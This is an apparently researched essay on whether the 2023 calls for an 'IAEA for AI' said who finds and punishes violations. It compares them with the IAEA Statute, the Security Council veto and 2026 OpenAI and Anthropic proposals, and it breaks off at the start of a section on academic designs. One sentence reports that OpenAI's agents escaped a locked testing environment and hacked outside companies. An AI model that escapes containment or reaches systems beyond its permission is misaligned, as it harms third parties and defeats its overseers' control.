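# What the 2023 calls for an "IAEA for AI" said about violations

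## The 2023 calls and how the IAEA itself handles a violation

In 2023, executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, academics and opinion writers called for an international AI agency, and many named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. "IAEA for AI" became shorthand for a body that would set rules for advanced AI and check that developers or governments keep them.

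A noncompliance provision is the part of a treaty or proposal that sets out what happens after inspectors find a violation. The 2023 texts differ considerably on this. Some specify no consequence. Others leave the response to governments, which control trade and the supply of AI chips, and a few give an international body a role. The IAEA has had a noncompliance provision since its founding and has applied it to several states, so it is the obvious comparison for the 2023 texts. That provision gives the agency less power to punish than the popular image of a nuclear watchdog suggests.

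### The calls, April to August 2023

Most of the calls came within five months. On 21 April the journalist Robert Wright noted in *The world's very big AI test* (2023) that a mid-April piece in the Financial Times had suggested that an intergovernmental organisation might take over some kinds of AI research. That same week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of eventual international treaties on AI, and The Economist published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel. The article called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". According to Wright, it offered the IAEA as one template and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, as a softer one.

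Marcus took the idea to a US Senate hearing in mid-May, where Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also testified. Marcus recalls being surprised when Altman, who had privately expressed support beforehand, repeated it in front of the senators. On 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which they said they expected that "something like an IAEA" would eventually be needed to oversee the most powerful systems.

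The idea reached the United Nations on 12 June, when the Secretary-General, António Guterres, held a press briefing on online disinformation. In the *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he repeated developers' warning that AI is an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. When reporters pressed him on AI, he said he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He liked that the IAEA had a solid base of knowledge and that, "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions". On 18 July the United Kingdom, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting on AI, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for AI 'that bridges divides', rather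 than pushing us apart* (2023).

Academic proposals followed in July and August. Lewis Ho and co-authors outlined an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Robert Trager and co-authors then proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not firms, as meeting AI standards.

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Akash Wasil found that proposals for such a body varied but generally described an institution that would ensure safe development, set and monitor safety standards, and spread the benefits of the technology around the world. That list does not include punishing violators. Guterres's word "limited" also suggests that punishment was not part of the idea, and the IAEA's founding treaty shows what the limits are.

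### The IAEA procedure, step by step

The IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, packs the core of the noncompliance procedure into one paragraph, Article XII.C. It runs as follows:

1. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who heads the Agency's staff.
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors". Nothing in the wording allows the Director General to hold it back.
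3. The Board calls on the state to "remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may cut or suspend assistance that the Agency or a member is providing. It may also call for the return of materials and equipment.
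6. The Agency may suspend the state from the privileges and rights of membership. Article XIX reserves this for persistent violators and leaves the decision to the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, which needs a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority.

The most important words are "which it finds to have occurred". Inspectors send evidence to the Board, which consists of governments, and only a Board vote can turn that evidence into a finding, a formal decision that a state has broken a rule. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) says the Board has 35 member states, of which 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected for two-year terms. Under Article VI, a finding requires a simple majority of those present and voting, and no member has a veto. At a meeting with a bare quorum of 24,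 13 votes would be enough.

Once the Board has made a finding, the Statute requires it to report that finding to the Security Council. Formally sending a finding to a body with power to act is called a referral. Wasil writes that the Agency can issue "recommendations" to the Council, but the report is mandatory, and Article XII.C does not ask the Board to propose a response. The report does not commit the Council to any action.

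The Agency's own penalties make sense for a supplier, which is what the drafters of 1956 expected the IAEA to be. Article XII.C refers to the "recipient State", Article IX lets members place nuclear material at the Agency's disposal, and Article XI lets a state ask the Agency for help in securing it for a project. A state that got its reactor fuel this way had much more to lose than one that built its programme from its own resources or bought it elsewhere. Similarly, an AI agency that supplied no models and no compute (the computing power used to train or run them) would have nothing of this kind to withdraw.

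#### How much proof the Board needs

Inspectors are unlikely to catch a state with a finished bomb, and the negotiators of the IAEA's later agreements on safeguards (its inspections and accounting checks) knew this. The template for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state without proof of diversion if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. Under paragraph 22, the state cannot appeal such a finding to the arbitral tribunal that hears other disputes under the agreement.

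The Statute has "shall report" where the template has "may", so the two documents seem to conflict. John Carlson, in *IAEA safeguards* (2022), argues from the negotiating record that "may" lets the Board act on strong suspicion but does not let it withhold a finding it has already made. He adds that a state's refusal to cooperate is itself a material breach, so the Board need not reach a view on diversion.

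#### What the Board has done in practice

Even on Carlson's reading, the Board has wide discretion because it can decline to find noncompliance. By June 2022 the IAEA had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In two other cases, South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, the Board considered failures to declare nuclear material or activities very serious but did not find noncompliance. A referral also does not always follow a finding promptly. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, but The Express Tribune (2026) reports that sending the case to the Security Council took a separate resolution, which passed only in September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

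Trevor Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) reviewed the earlier cases and concluded that none had followed the direct procedure set out in the Statute. Findlay considers political controversy inevitable because governments with "divergent interests and allegiances" make the final judgement.

The IAEA has no agreed definition of noncompliance, and Carlson and Findlay disagree about whether to seek one. Carlson thinks the lack of a definition could damage the credibility of the whole system, so he wants member states to work out a common understanding. Findlay doubts that careful drafting would help, because the hard cases are ambiguous, "suspicious but not damning", and any definition would be disputed in those cases. Findlay would rather keep the Board flexible and the inspectors' role strictly technical, and approves of the staff's decision in 2003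 that they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in every instance.

An AI agency would face a harder version of this argument. Nuclear inspectors' technical conclusion is a figure for the material unaccounted for in each area, with limits of accuracy. An AI agency might be able to produce a comparable figure for compute. Whether a model meets a safety standard is much harder to define precisely, so a board of governments would have more room to disagree about whether a violation had occurred.

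### What the Security Council can do, and who can stop it

The Security Council's powers come from the UN Charter, and an IAEA report does not trigger them automatically. Before the Council can impose anything, Article 39 requires it to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose measures short of force under Article 41, such as a full or partial halt to economic relations, transport and communications. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows it to act with air, sea or land forces. Article 25 binds every UN member to carry out its decisions.

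Those members also have to carry out the Council's decisions. Wasil and colleagues note that each state has to implement sanctions nationally and report back to the UN. For military action, the Council depends on forces that members make available. The General Assembly receives the same IAEA report, but it can only discuss the case and make recommendations. While the Council is handling a case, Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on it unless the Council asks for one.

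A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can therefore veto a proposal by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member with doubts about a resolution can abstain to let it through, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*.

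The UN Charter only partly prevents a state from voting in its own case. Under Article 27, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. It does not have to abstain from votes on sanctions or force, which fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself or an ally. Even after a majority of the IAEA Board finds that a state broke the rules, one permanent member can block any binding UN measure in response.

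### Whom the inspections cover

The duty to accept full inspections comes from a separate 1968 treaty, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article III requires each "non-nuclear-weapon State" that joins to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that meet this definition are also the five with a veto in the UN Security Council. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, although all five have since voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the IAEA.

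The IAEA procedure has been used in easier cases than its reputation suggests, because none of the six states on Carlson's list is a permanent member of the Security Council. An agency for advanced AI would face harder cases from the start, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto.

Two other articles bear on enforcement. Under Article X, a state may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The template safeguards agreement stays in force only while the state remains a party, so leaving ends the duty to accept full inspections under it. The nuclear system also relies on suppliers. Under Article III, every party undertakes not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards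 apply to the material. Exporting governments carry this out themselves and don't need a Board finding or a Security Council vote first.

### Five questions for every text

The phrase "IAEA for AI" combines several questions that the nuclear documents treat separately, the first being who is answerable. Under the template agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, so if a private utility hides uranium, its government is in breach. The state must also run its own accounting system, which the Agency then checks. Companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An author in 2023 could therefore propose an agency that dealt with firms directly or one that held governments responsible for their firms, as the IAEA does. An agency that dealt with firms directly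 would need some power over companies in countries that might not cooperate.

The other questions cover what happens after a violation. A proposal may give an agency excellent inspectors without naming anyone to decide whether their evidence shows a violation. It may provide for a finding and a public report but no penalty, or for a penalty that one government can block. The table answers the five questions for the IAEA, the model case.

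| Question | Answer for the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty, a firm or a state? | The state, which also answers for private operators under its jurisdiction |
| Who decides that a breach occurred? | The Board of Governors, by simple majority, on evidence from inspectors |
| Who learns of it? | All IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |
| What follows? | A demand for a remedy, then possible loss of assistance and, for persistent violators, of membership rights; separately, any sanctions or force the Security Council chooses |
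| Who carries that out, and can anyone block it? | The Board and the General Conference decide on the Agency's own measures, and no state has a veto there. UN member states carry out the Council's measures, which any of the five permanent members can veto |

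## Industry statements: an inspector with no stated penalty

*Governance of superintelligence*, the best-known company text of 2023, devotes a single paragraph to the proposed agency. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever describe an authority with considerable power to examine AI developers and set terms for them, but they do not say what it should do if a developer ignores those terms. The table applies the five questions from the IAEA comparison to their statement.

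| Question | Answer in the 2023 statement by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty, a firm or a state? | Any "effort" above a threshold of capability or compute, which seems to mean the developer itself |
| Who decides that a breach occurred? | The authority can test for compliance, but the authors describe no board, vote or other procedure for a finding |
| Who learns of it? | Not stated |
| What follows? | Not stated |
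| Who carries that out, and can anyone block it? | Not stated |

### What the agency could do

"Governance of superintelligence" says the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security". The list ends with "etc.", so it is not meant to be complete.

If a company trains a model above the threshold and the model fails the authority's tests, the authority could limit how widely the company deploys it. This would hurt the company, and it is a stronger power than any the IAEA has, since the IAEA generally cannot tell a state how many reactors to run. But the restriction works only if the company obeys it. The proposal includes no next step, such as a fine or a report to governments, if the company turns inspectors away or releases the model anyway. It also does not discuss what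 happens if a government shelters the company.

All the listed powers therefore involve setting conditions and checking that they are met. The IAEA has weaker powers over day-to-day operations than the proposed body would, but its Statute does include a response to defiance. The comparison with the IAEA could be read as implying referral to the Security Council, though OpenAI's statement never mentions the Council.

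The statement later hints at one more tool, licensing. It says companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a capability threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". This suggests that models above the threshold would need licences, and an authority that grants a licence can usually revoke it. However, the statement does not list licensing among the agency's powers or mention revoking a licence.

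### Two passages that come close to enforcement

In the first passage, which comes before the paragraph on the agency, "Governance of superintelligence" suggests that "we could collectively agree" to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, "with the backing power of a new organization". "Backing power" is the closest the text comes to the language of enforcement. The phrase could mean that the organisation would punish a developer that exceeded the cap, or only that it would measure each developer's progress, so that the others could trust the agreement and respond themselves if someone cheated. The IAEA mostly does the latter. "We" could mean the leading companies or humanity in general, and a cap agreed among companies would need different backing from one agreed among states.

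In the other passage, companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement those requirements, and the international agency would come later. A company that broke a voluntary commitment would risk little more than its reputation. Penalties would most naturally enter the plan at the national stage, where countries could use ordinary law to impose fines, issue court orders or revoke licences.

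The plan leaves open what would happen to those national penalties once the agency exists. If they stayed in force, the agency could inspect and leave punishment to national regulators. This is probably the most workable version of the plan, but it would still depend on each government's willingness to act against its own companies.

#### The doubt about surveillance

Near the end of its statement, OpenAI explains why it is building the technology at all. One reason it gives is that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. It points out that superintelligence costs less to build every year, that the number of builders is rising quickly, and that the potential gains are enormous.

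They offer this as an argument against trying to stop development, and it does not strictly contradict their support for an agency. Supervising a few very large projects is easier than preventing every project in the world, and they hope that tracking compute and energy use would make supervision practical. But the trends they cite would make supervision harder too. As costs fall, more developers can cross a fixed capability threshold, and some will need less compute to do it. A surveillance regime might also miss a developer determined to evade the agency. Compute tracking helps to detect a violation, but they propose nothing comparable for responding to one.

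### Altman's testimony and Microsoft's blueprint

Six days before the statement appeared, Altman had been more specific about penalties inside the United States. At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman replied that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. His written testimony paired licensing or registration with incentives for full compliance. A company that kept operating after losing its licence would be breaking American law, and the government already has courts and prosecutors to deal with that.

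He did not extend this to the international level. When he cited the IAEA as a precedent, he pointed to the chip supply chain and to American power over the companies involved. He presented that leverage as a way to get other countries to join common standards, and did not tie it to a response if one broke them.

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May 2023, also relied on national licensing, both for developers of highly capable models and for operators of the data centres that run them. This implies that a developer that doesn't meet the requirements can't lawfully release its model. Microsoft also proposed "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. These would let people slow or stop a malfunctioning system, so they are a technical safeguard rather than a penalty for breaking a rule.

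Microsoft drew on civil aviation for its international proposal. It wanted a framework connecting national laws so that a system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. Under this arrangement, the main sanction would be a national regulator's refusal to certify, and an international body would not need to punish anyone.

Microsoft returned to the subject in 2024 with *Global Governance*, a collection of expert case studies that includes one on the IAEA by Trevor Findlay. In the opening chapter, Microsoft listed four functions for international AI governance: monitoring and managing serious risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. It called consistent enforcement of rules "critical", but enforcement is not one of the four functions. The closest is managing risks, which a body can do through research and coordination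 without any authority over violators.

### The case for leaving penalties open

A company has decent reasons not to specify penalties in a first statement. States would have to create the agency and give it any power over them, as Guterres told reporters the following month. Three executives drafting sanctions against governments would have looked presumptuous, and companies drafting penalties for their own industry would have invited suspicion that they were going easy on themselves. OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide the bounds for AI systems democratically, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

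It is also hard to set a fair penalty for breaking a rule that nobody has written. "Governance of superintelligence" called making superintelligence safe an open research question. Until that research advances, an agency can't say precisely what a safe system is, and a heavy penalty for missing a vague standard would mostly punish companies for being unlucky or unpopular. The early stages of the plan were also voluntary, and a company that expects punishment for whatever inspectors find has good reason to stay out, or to disclose less once it joins.

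These arguments justify leaving the size and type of penalty open, but they are much less convincing as reasons for not saying who decides that a violation has occurred and who hears about it. The IAEA Statute settled both points in 1956, before the Agency had inspected anything, without defining noncompliance in detail. OpenAI could have added a sentence proposing that the authority report violations to member governments, without committing anyone to a particular sanction.

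### Whether the 2026 proposals fill the gap

By 2026 the argument that it was too early had become much weaker. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism.

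#### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition to coordinate common standards among governments, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Two days later, Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts. In that account, he proposes no steps after verification and gives the Council no role in dealing with a country that fails it.

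Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 statement, made a more detailed proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

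A numerical score would make part of an inspector's job easier, since they could measure whether a model had crossed an agreed perplexity threshold. Someone would still have to judge whether its developer had "sufficient" safeguards. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules. The post is less detailed in this respect than the 2023 statement, which at least included an inspector.

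In his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what a company would have to obey today, because no value has been set for the limit and so nobody can find a company in breach of it. It is too harsh about what Altman and Brockman want, since they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

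OpenAI's argument shows why the missing penalty matters. Constantin reports that the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which each company does better by pressing ahead, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. A promise to slow down does not change those incentives, because a company that breaks it gains ground on those that keep it. The incentives change only if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighs the value of the lead.

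In another post on AI policy, OpenAI had also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Someone would still have to act if a company carried on when the standard required it to stop.

#### Anthropic's evaluators and its proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said more about who should do the checking. His September plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to employees'. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models behave. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.

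Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor, however, works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR, the research organisation that Amodei gives as an example of an evaluator, has no such authority over an AI company, so an adverse report from it would matter only if the company or a government acted on it.

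Legislation could supply the authority. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier in general. A statute would have to attach penalties to these duties. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that American legislation had largely stalled by then, although Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

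Amodei does name one consequence for companies that cause harm. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that AI companies that fail to exercise reasonable care should stay liable under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, even if the companies comply with AI legislation. But tort claims require an injury, so no one could sue a company that skipped an audit or exceeded a speed limit without hurting anyone. Amodei says liability is not enough to ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

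The framework that Amodei set out in June 2026, around his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), has the clearest penalty of any of these company proposals. Axios covered its central demand in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to a summary on besthub.dev, governments would have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, and penalties would be tied to a company's global annual revenue and rise for repeat violations. That secondhand account is weak evidence for the details, but if it is accurate, Amodei had answered most of the five questions for a single country: the company owes the duty, and the government blocks the model and imposes the fine.

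A fine of this kind takes account of a company's size, so a very large developer could not treat it as a minor expense. But a government can collect only from companies that have assets or customers in its territory, so a foreign developer with neither could ignore the fine.

For such developers, and for the governments behind them, Amodei relies on diplomacy and export controls on chips. The third step of his September plan is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. In the November essay, he describes this step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States could punish a violation by tightening export controls, or reward compliance by relaxing them. Controls that stay the same whatever China does may slow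 its developers, but they give China no reason to keep an agreement.

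## Op-eds and public appeals for an international AI agency

In an article in The Economist on 18 April 2023, a month before OpenAI's statement, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called on governments, technology companies, non-profits and academics to support a neutral, non-profit agency for "collaboratively finding governance and technical solutions". They were worried about misinformation, cybercrime and AI-designed toxins. They mentioned penalties once, when they suggested that the agency, as part of its work on misinformation, could ask how spreading it on a wide scale "might be penalised". They did not say who would impose the penalty.

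Even this penalty has little to do with breaking the agency's own rules. It would presumably apply to whoever spread the false material, such as a political campaign using a chatbot, not to a developer that failed a safety check. In the article's other examples, the agency gives advice or builds tools. If an employer pasted a job candidate's file into ChatGPT and asked for a verdict, nobody could be sure the answer was free of bias, so Marcus and Reuel wanted the agency to work out how to handle such "off-label" uses and develop ways of auditing them. For AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that let amateurs link several AI systems together, they wanted experts on call to offer quick guidance.

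They offered two precedents without choosing between them. They cited the IAEA for its "inspection rights" and the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model "with less focus on enforcement", in which countries make their own laws after taking advice from a global agency. A violator's case could reach the Security Council under the IAEA model but would stay with national law under the aviation model, as they describe it. The phrase "less focus on enforcement" suggests that they saw the IAEA as more focused on enforcement, although inspection is the only IAEA power they mention.

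They wrote that no solution would succeed unless both governments and companies were on board, and this reliance on consent may explain the gap. Reuel, at least, does not seem to have objected to penalties in principle, since she later co-authored the August 2023 plan to certify states and restrict trade with those that fail.

### A reply that expected punishment

The question about misinformation drew an angry response, the Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. It warned that through such an agency a "highly invasive, active, and empowered government" could monitor how people use AI and punish anyone who used it for unapproved purposes. Its author, who mentions writing a Wall Street Journal piece with the economist Abigail Devereaux, appears to be Roger Koppl, a finance professor at Syracuse University. Wichita State University's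 *Devereaux co-authors article in Wall Street Journal* (2022) names Koppl as her co-author.

Koppl conceded that governments, "not the IAAI itself" (the proposed agency), would impose any penalties. But he objected that a president who wanted to silence critics could point to an international panel of experts and say that the panel, not the president, had judged their claims false. He compared the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in 2022 and soon disbanded. He argued that experts given power will eventually abuse it.

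Koppl's account of what Marcus and Reuel proposed is unfair. They suggested looking into penalties, and only for spreading misinformation on a wide scale. On the technical side, they wanted to begin by measuring how much misinformation there is and how fast it is growing. Koppl presented this as a threat to individual readers, who would be penalised if "found to have spread misinformation", a phrase he put in quotation marks but Marcus and Reuel did not write. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists their agency under political consensus-building and norm-setting, separately from the proposals for enforcing standards.

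Koppl's reply is stronger as a warning. A finding can do damage even when the body that makes it has no power to punish, because it gives others grounds to act. The IAEA Board's findings matter largely for that reason, and some governments would welcome similar grounds for acting against speech they dislike. Koppl does not discuss the "off-label" passage, which is better evidence for his case because it is where Marcus and Reuel come closest to proposing an agency that takes positions on what people may do with a chatbot.

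He also asked who would sign such an agreement. He pointed out that the IAEA is an organisation of governments with measurable goals, while the mass of people who use generative AI cannot sign one. Marcus and Reuel give no clear answer, since they invite everyone from governments to "society at large" to take part. But users would not need to sign if governments accepted the duty on their behalf, as they already do for private operators of nuclear plants.

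### Power over companies and their models

In Wired the same month, Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, called for a much stronger body. *AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight* (2023), a short notice of the article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was a fellow, explains that she wanted this because generative AI causes social, economic and political disruption that no government can handle alone and no company is willing or able to handle.

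According to *International AI Institutions*, which quotes Chowdhury at length, industry would advise her proposed body but would have to obey its "independent binding decisions". The body could require changes to the design or use of a generative AI model, "or even halt their use altogether if necessary", so a company that has done wrong may have to alter its model or withdraw it. CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, counts Chowdhury among those who pushed for an IAEA-like organisation, but these powers go well beyond the IAEA's.

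An international body has no police, so it would depend on governments to enforce such an order, either where the company is based or where it has customers. Chowdhury's funding plan would also depend on governments. She wanted every company that creates or uses generative AI to fund the body without conditions, which would keep donors from influencing its decisions. But unless governments made the payments compulsory, a company could still threaten to stop paying.

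Political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, discussed institutions in more detail in *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs. They thought the nuclear comparison was going out of date because private companies control AI and models are far easier to copy than weapons. They proposed at least three institutions: a scientific panel to advise governments, an arrangement between the United States and China with guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to crises.

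The board would have the clearest power over a violator. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, it could take the model down or direct national authorities to do so. This goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, on which the proposal is based. Bremmer and Suleyman describe that body as assessing weaknesses in the financial system and coordinating what national and international authorities do about them. They do not define "extremely dangerous" or say who on the new board would make that judgement.

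Deleting a model's original upload also does nothing about copies that have already spread. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023, and Bremmer and Suleyman themselves warn that, once released, AI models "can and will be everywhere". *International AI Institutions* raises a similar doubt about emergency bodies in general, which might act far too slowly once people are already using a dangerous system. The power to take models down would be more useful against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, but Bremmer and Suleyman wanted it mainly for open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

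It is also unclear who could block the board. They write that states should always keep "final veto power over policy decisions". This comes in a passage about how much influence technology companies should have, so it probably means that governments could overrule companies when the rules are written. If it also meant that a government could stop a take-down on its own territory, the board would be weakest where a government was protecting the developer.

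Bremmer and Suleyman's general principle for violators is that leaving the system should be "costly enough to deter noncompliance". They wanted companies as well as states to sign agreements, so presumably the principle applies to both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak on this point, since a state can leave on three months' notice. A member can also stay in and cheat, and the prospect of losing the benefits of membership deters this only if the other members are prepared to expel the cheat or take those benefits away.

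Bremmer and Suleyman do not say what a state would lose by breaking the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced AI chips as a key incentive for states to join new institutions, which suggests that a violator could lose that access. Bremmer and Suleyman discuss chips only as something for inspectors to monitor and as a weapon in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. They come closest to coercion when they suggest that those two governments could cooperate against proliferation with "interventionist cybertools". This seems to mean hacking into dangerous systems to disable them, and the two states would do it themselves.

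### Oversight by governments and by treaty

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, asked for less in the Financial Times in April 2023. According to Longreads' summary of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged AI companies to collaborate instead of competing, put more money into alignment research (work on keeping AI systems from causing catastrophe), and be open to some kind of government oversight.

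Hogarth's essay is probably the mid-April piece Robert Wright mentioned, which raised the idea of intergovernmental AI research. Under such a plan, the violator would be anyone outside the joint project who continued research reserved for it. That is why some proposals for joint research, according to *International AI Institutions*, also give the project enforcement powers to keep everyone else out of that research.

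In May 2023 The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior UN officials, called for a treaty to create an AI safety agency. They encouraged countries to ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft it. They named the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models and insisted that the AI industry could not be left to regulate itself. A treaty normally binds the states that join it, which suggests that those states would have the duty to comply. In their statement, they did not say who would decide that a state had broken the treaty, who would be told or what would follow.

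*International AI Institutions* lists The Elders' agency among the enforcement proposals, although their statement describes no means of enforcement. The Elders may have thought that naming the two models was enough. Their deputy chair, Ban Ki-moon, was a former UN Secretary-General and would have known that the IAEA reports violations to the Security Council. They were also leaving the drafting to lawyers, who would eventually have had to consider a noncompliance provision. But copying the nuclear treaty would also mean deciding whether to copy its exemption for the leading powers, and The Elders did not say whether the United States and China would face the same inspections as other countries.

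Critics of the nuclear model mostly questioned whether such an agency could be negotiated or carry out inspections. The same review reports that Ian Stewart doubted whether inspectors could safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, while Bill Drexel and Michael Depp expected governments to find such intense oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate. If either objection is right, the agency would fail before anyone had to decide on a penalty.

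A treaty also does little about a country that never joins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down all large AI training runs, addressed this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, written for Time in March 2023. He said that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The Elders continued their campaign, with more emphasis on enforcement. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson repeated the request for an agency in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* and noted that the commitments governments and companies made there were still voluntary. That October, The Elders (2024) asked for "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but the UN measures they singled out for support were an international scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of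 which would have any power over a violator.

According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the Global Digital Compact that UN member states adopted in 2024 did not mention an international AI agency, and there was no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. After Juan Manuel Santos succeeded Robinson as chair of The Elders, the group's *Governments must act now* called for a more inclusive global dialogue with an essential role for the UN.

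Some writers think an agency should start without most of the world's governments. In July 2026, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an op-ed from the National University of Singapore, proposed beginning with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". No single government could stop such a coalition from forming. Its members could agree on penalties for one another, but they would have much less power over a developer in a country that stayed out. The op-ed acknowledges that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run.

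## The academic design for a frontier AI commission and a governance organization

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) identified tasks that might need to be carried out internationally and grouped them into four model bodies. Most of the public appeals had instead called for an AI version of an existing institution. Three of the eleven authors, including Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and another author did contract work for it. The rest, including Robert Trager, Rumman Chowdhury and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came from universities and research institutes. Chowdhury had called in Wired for a body able to halt AI models.

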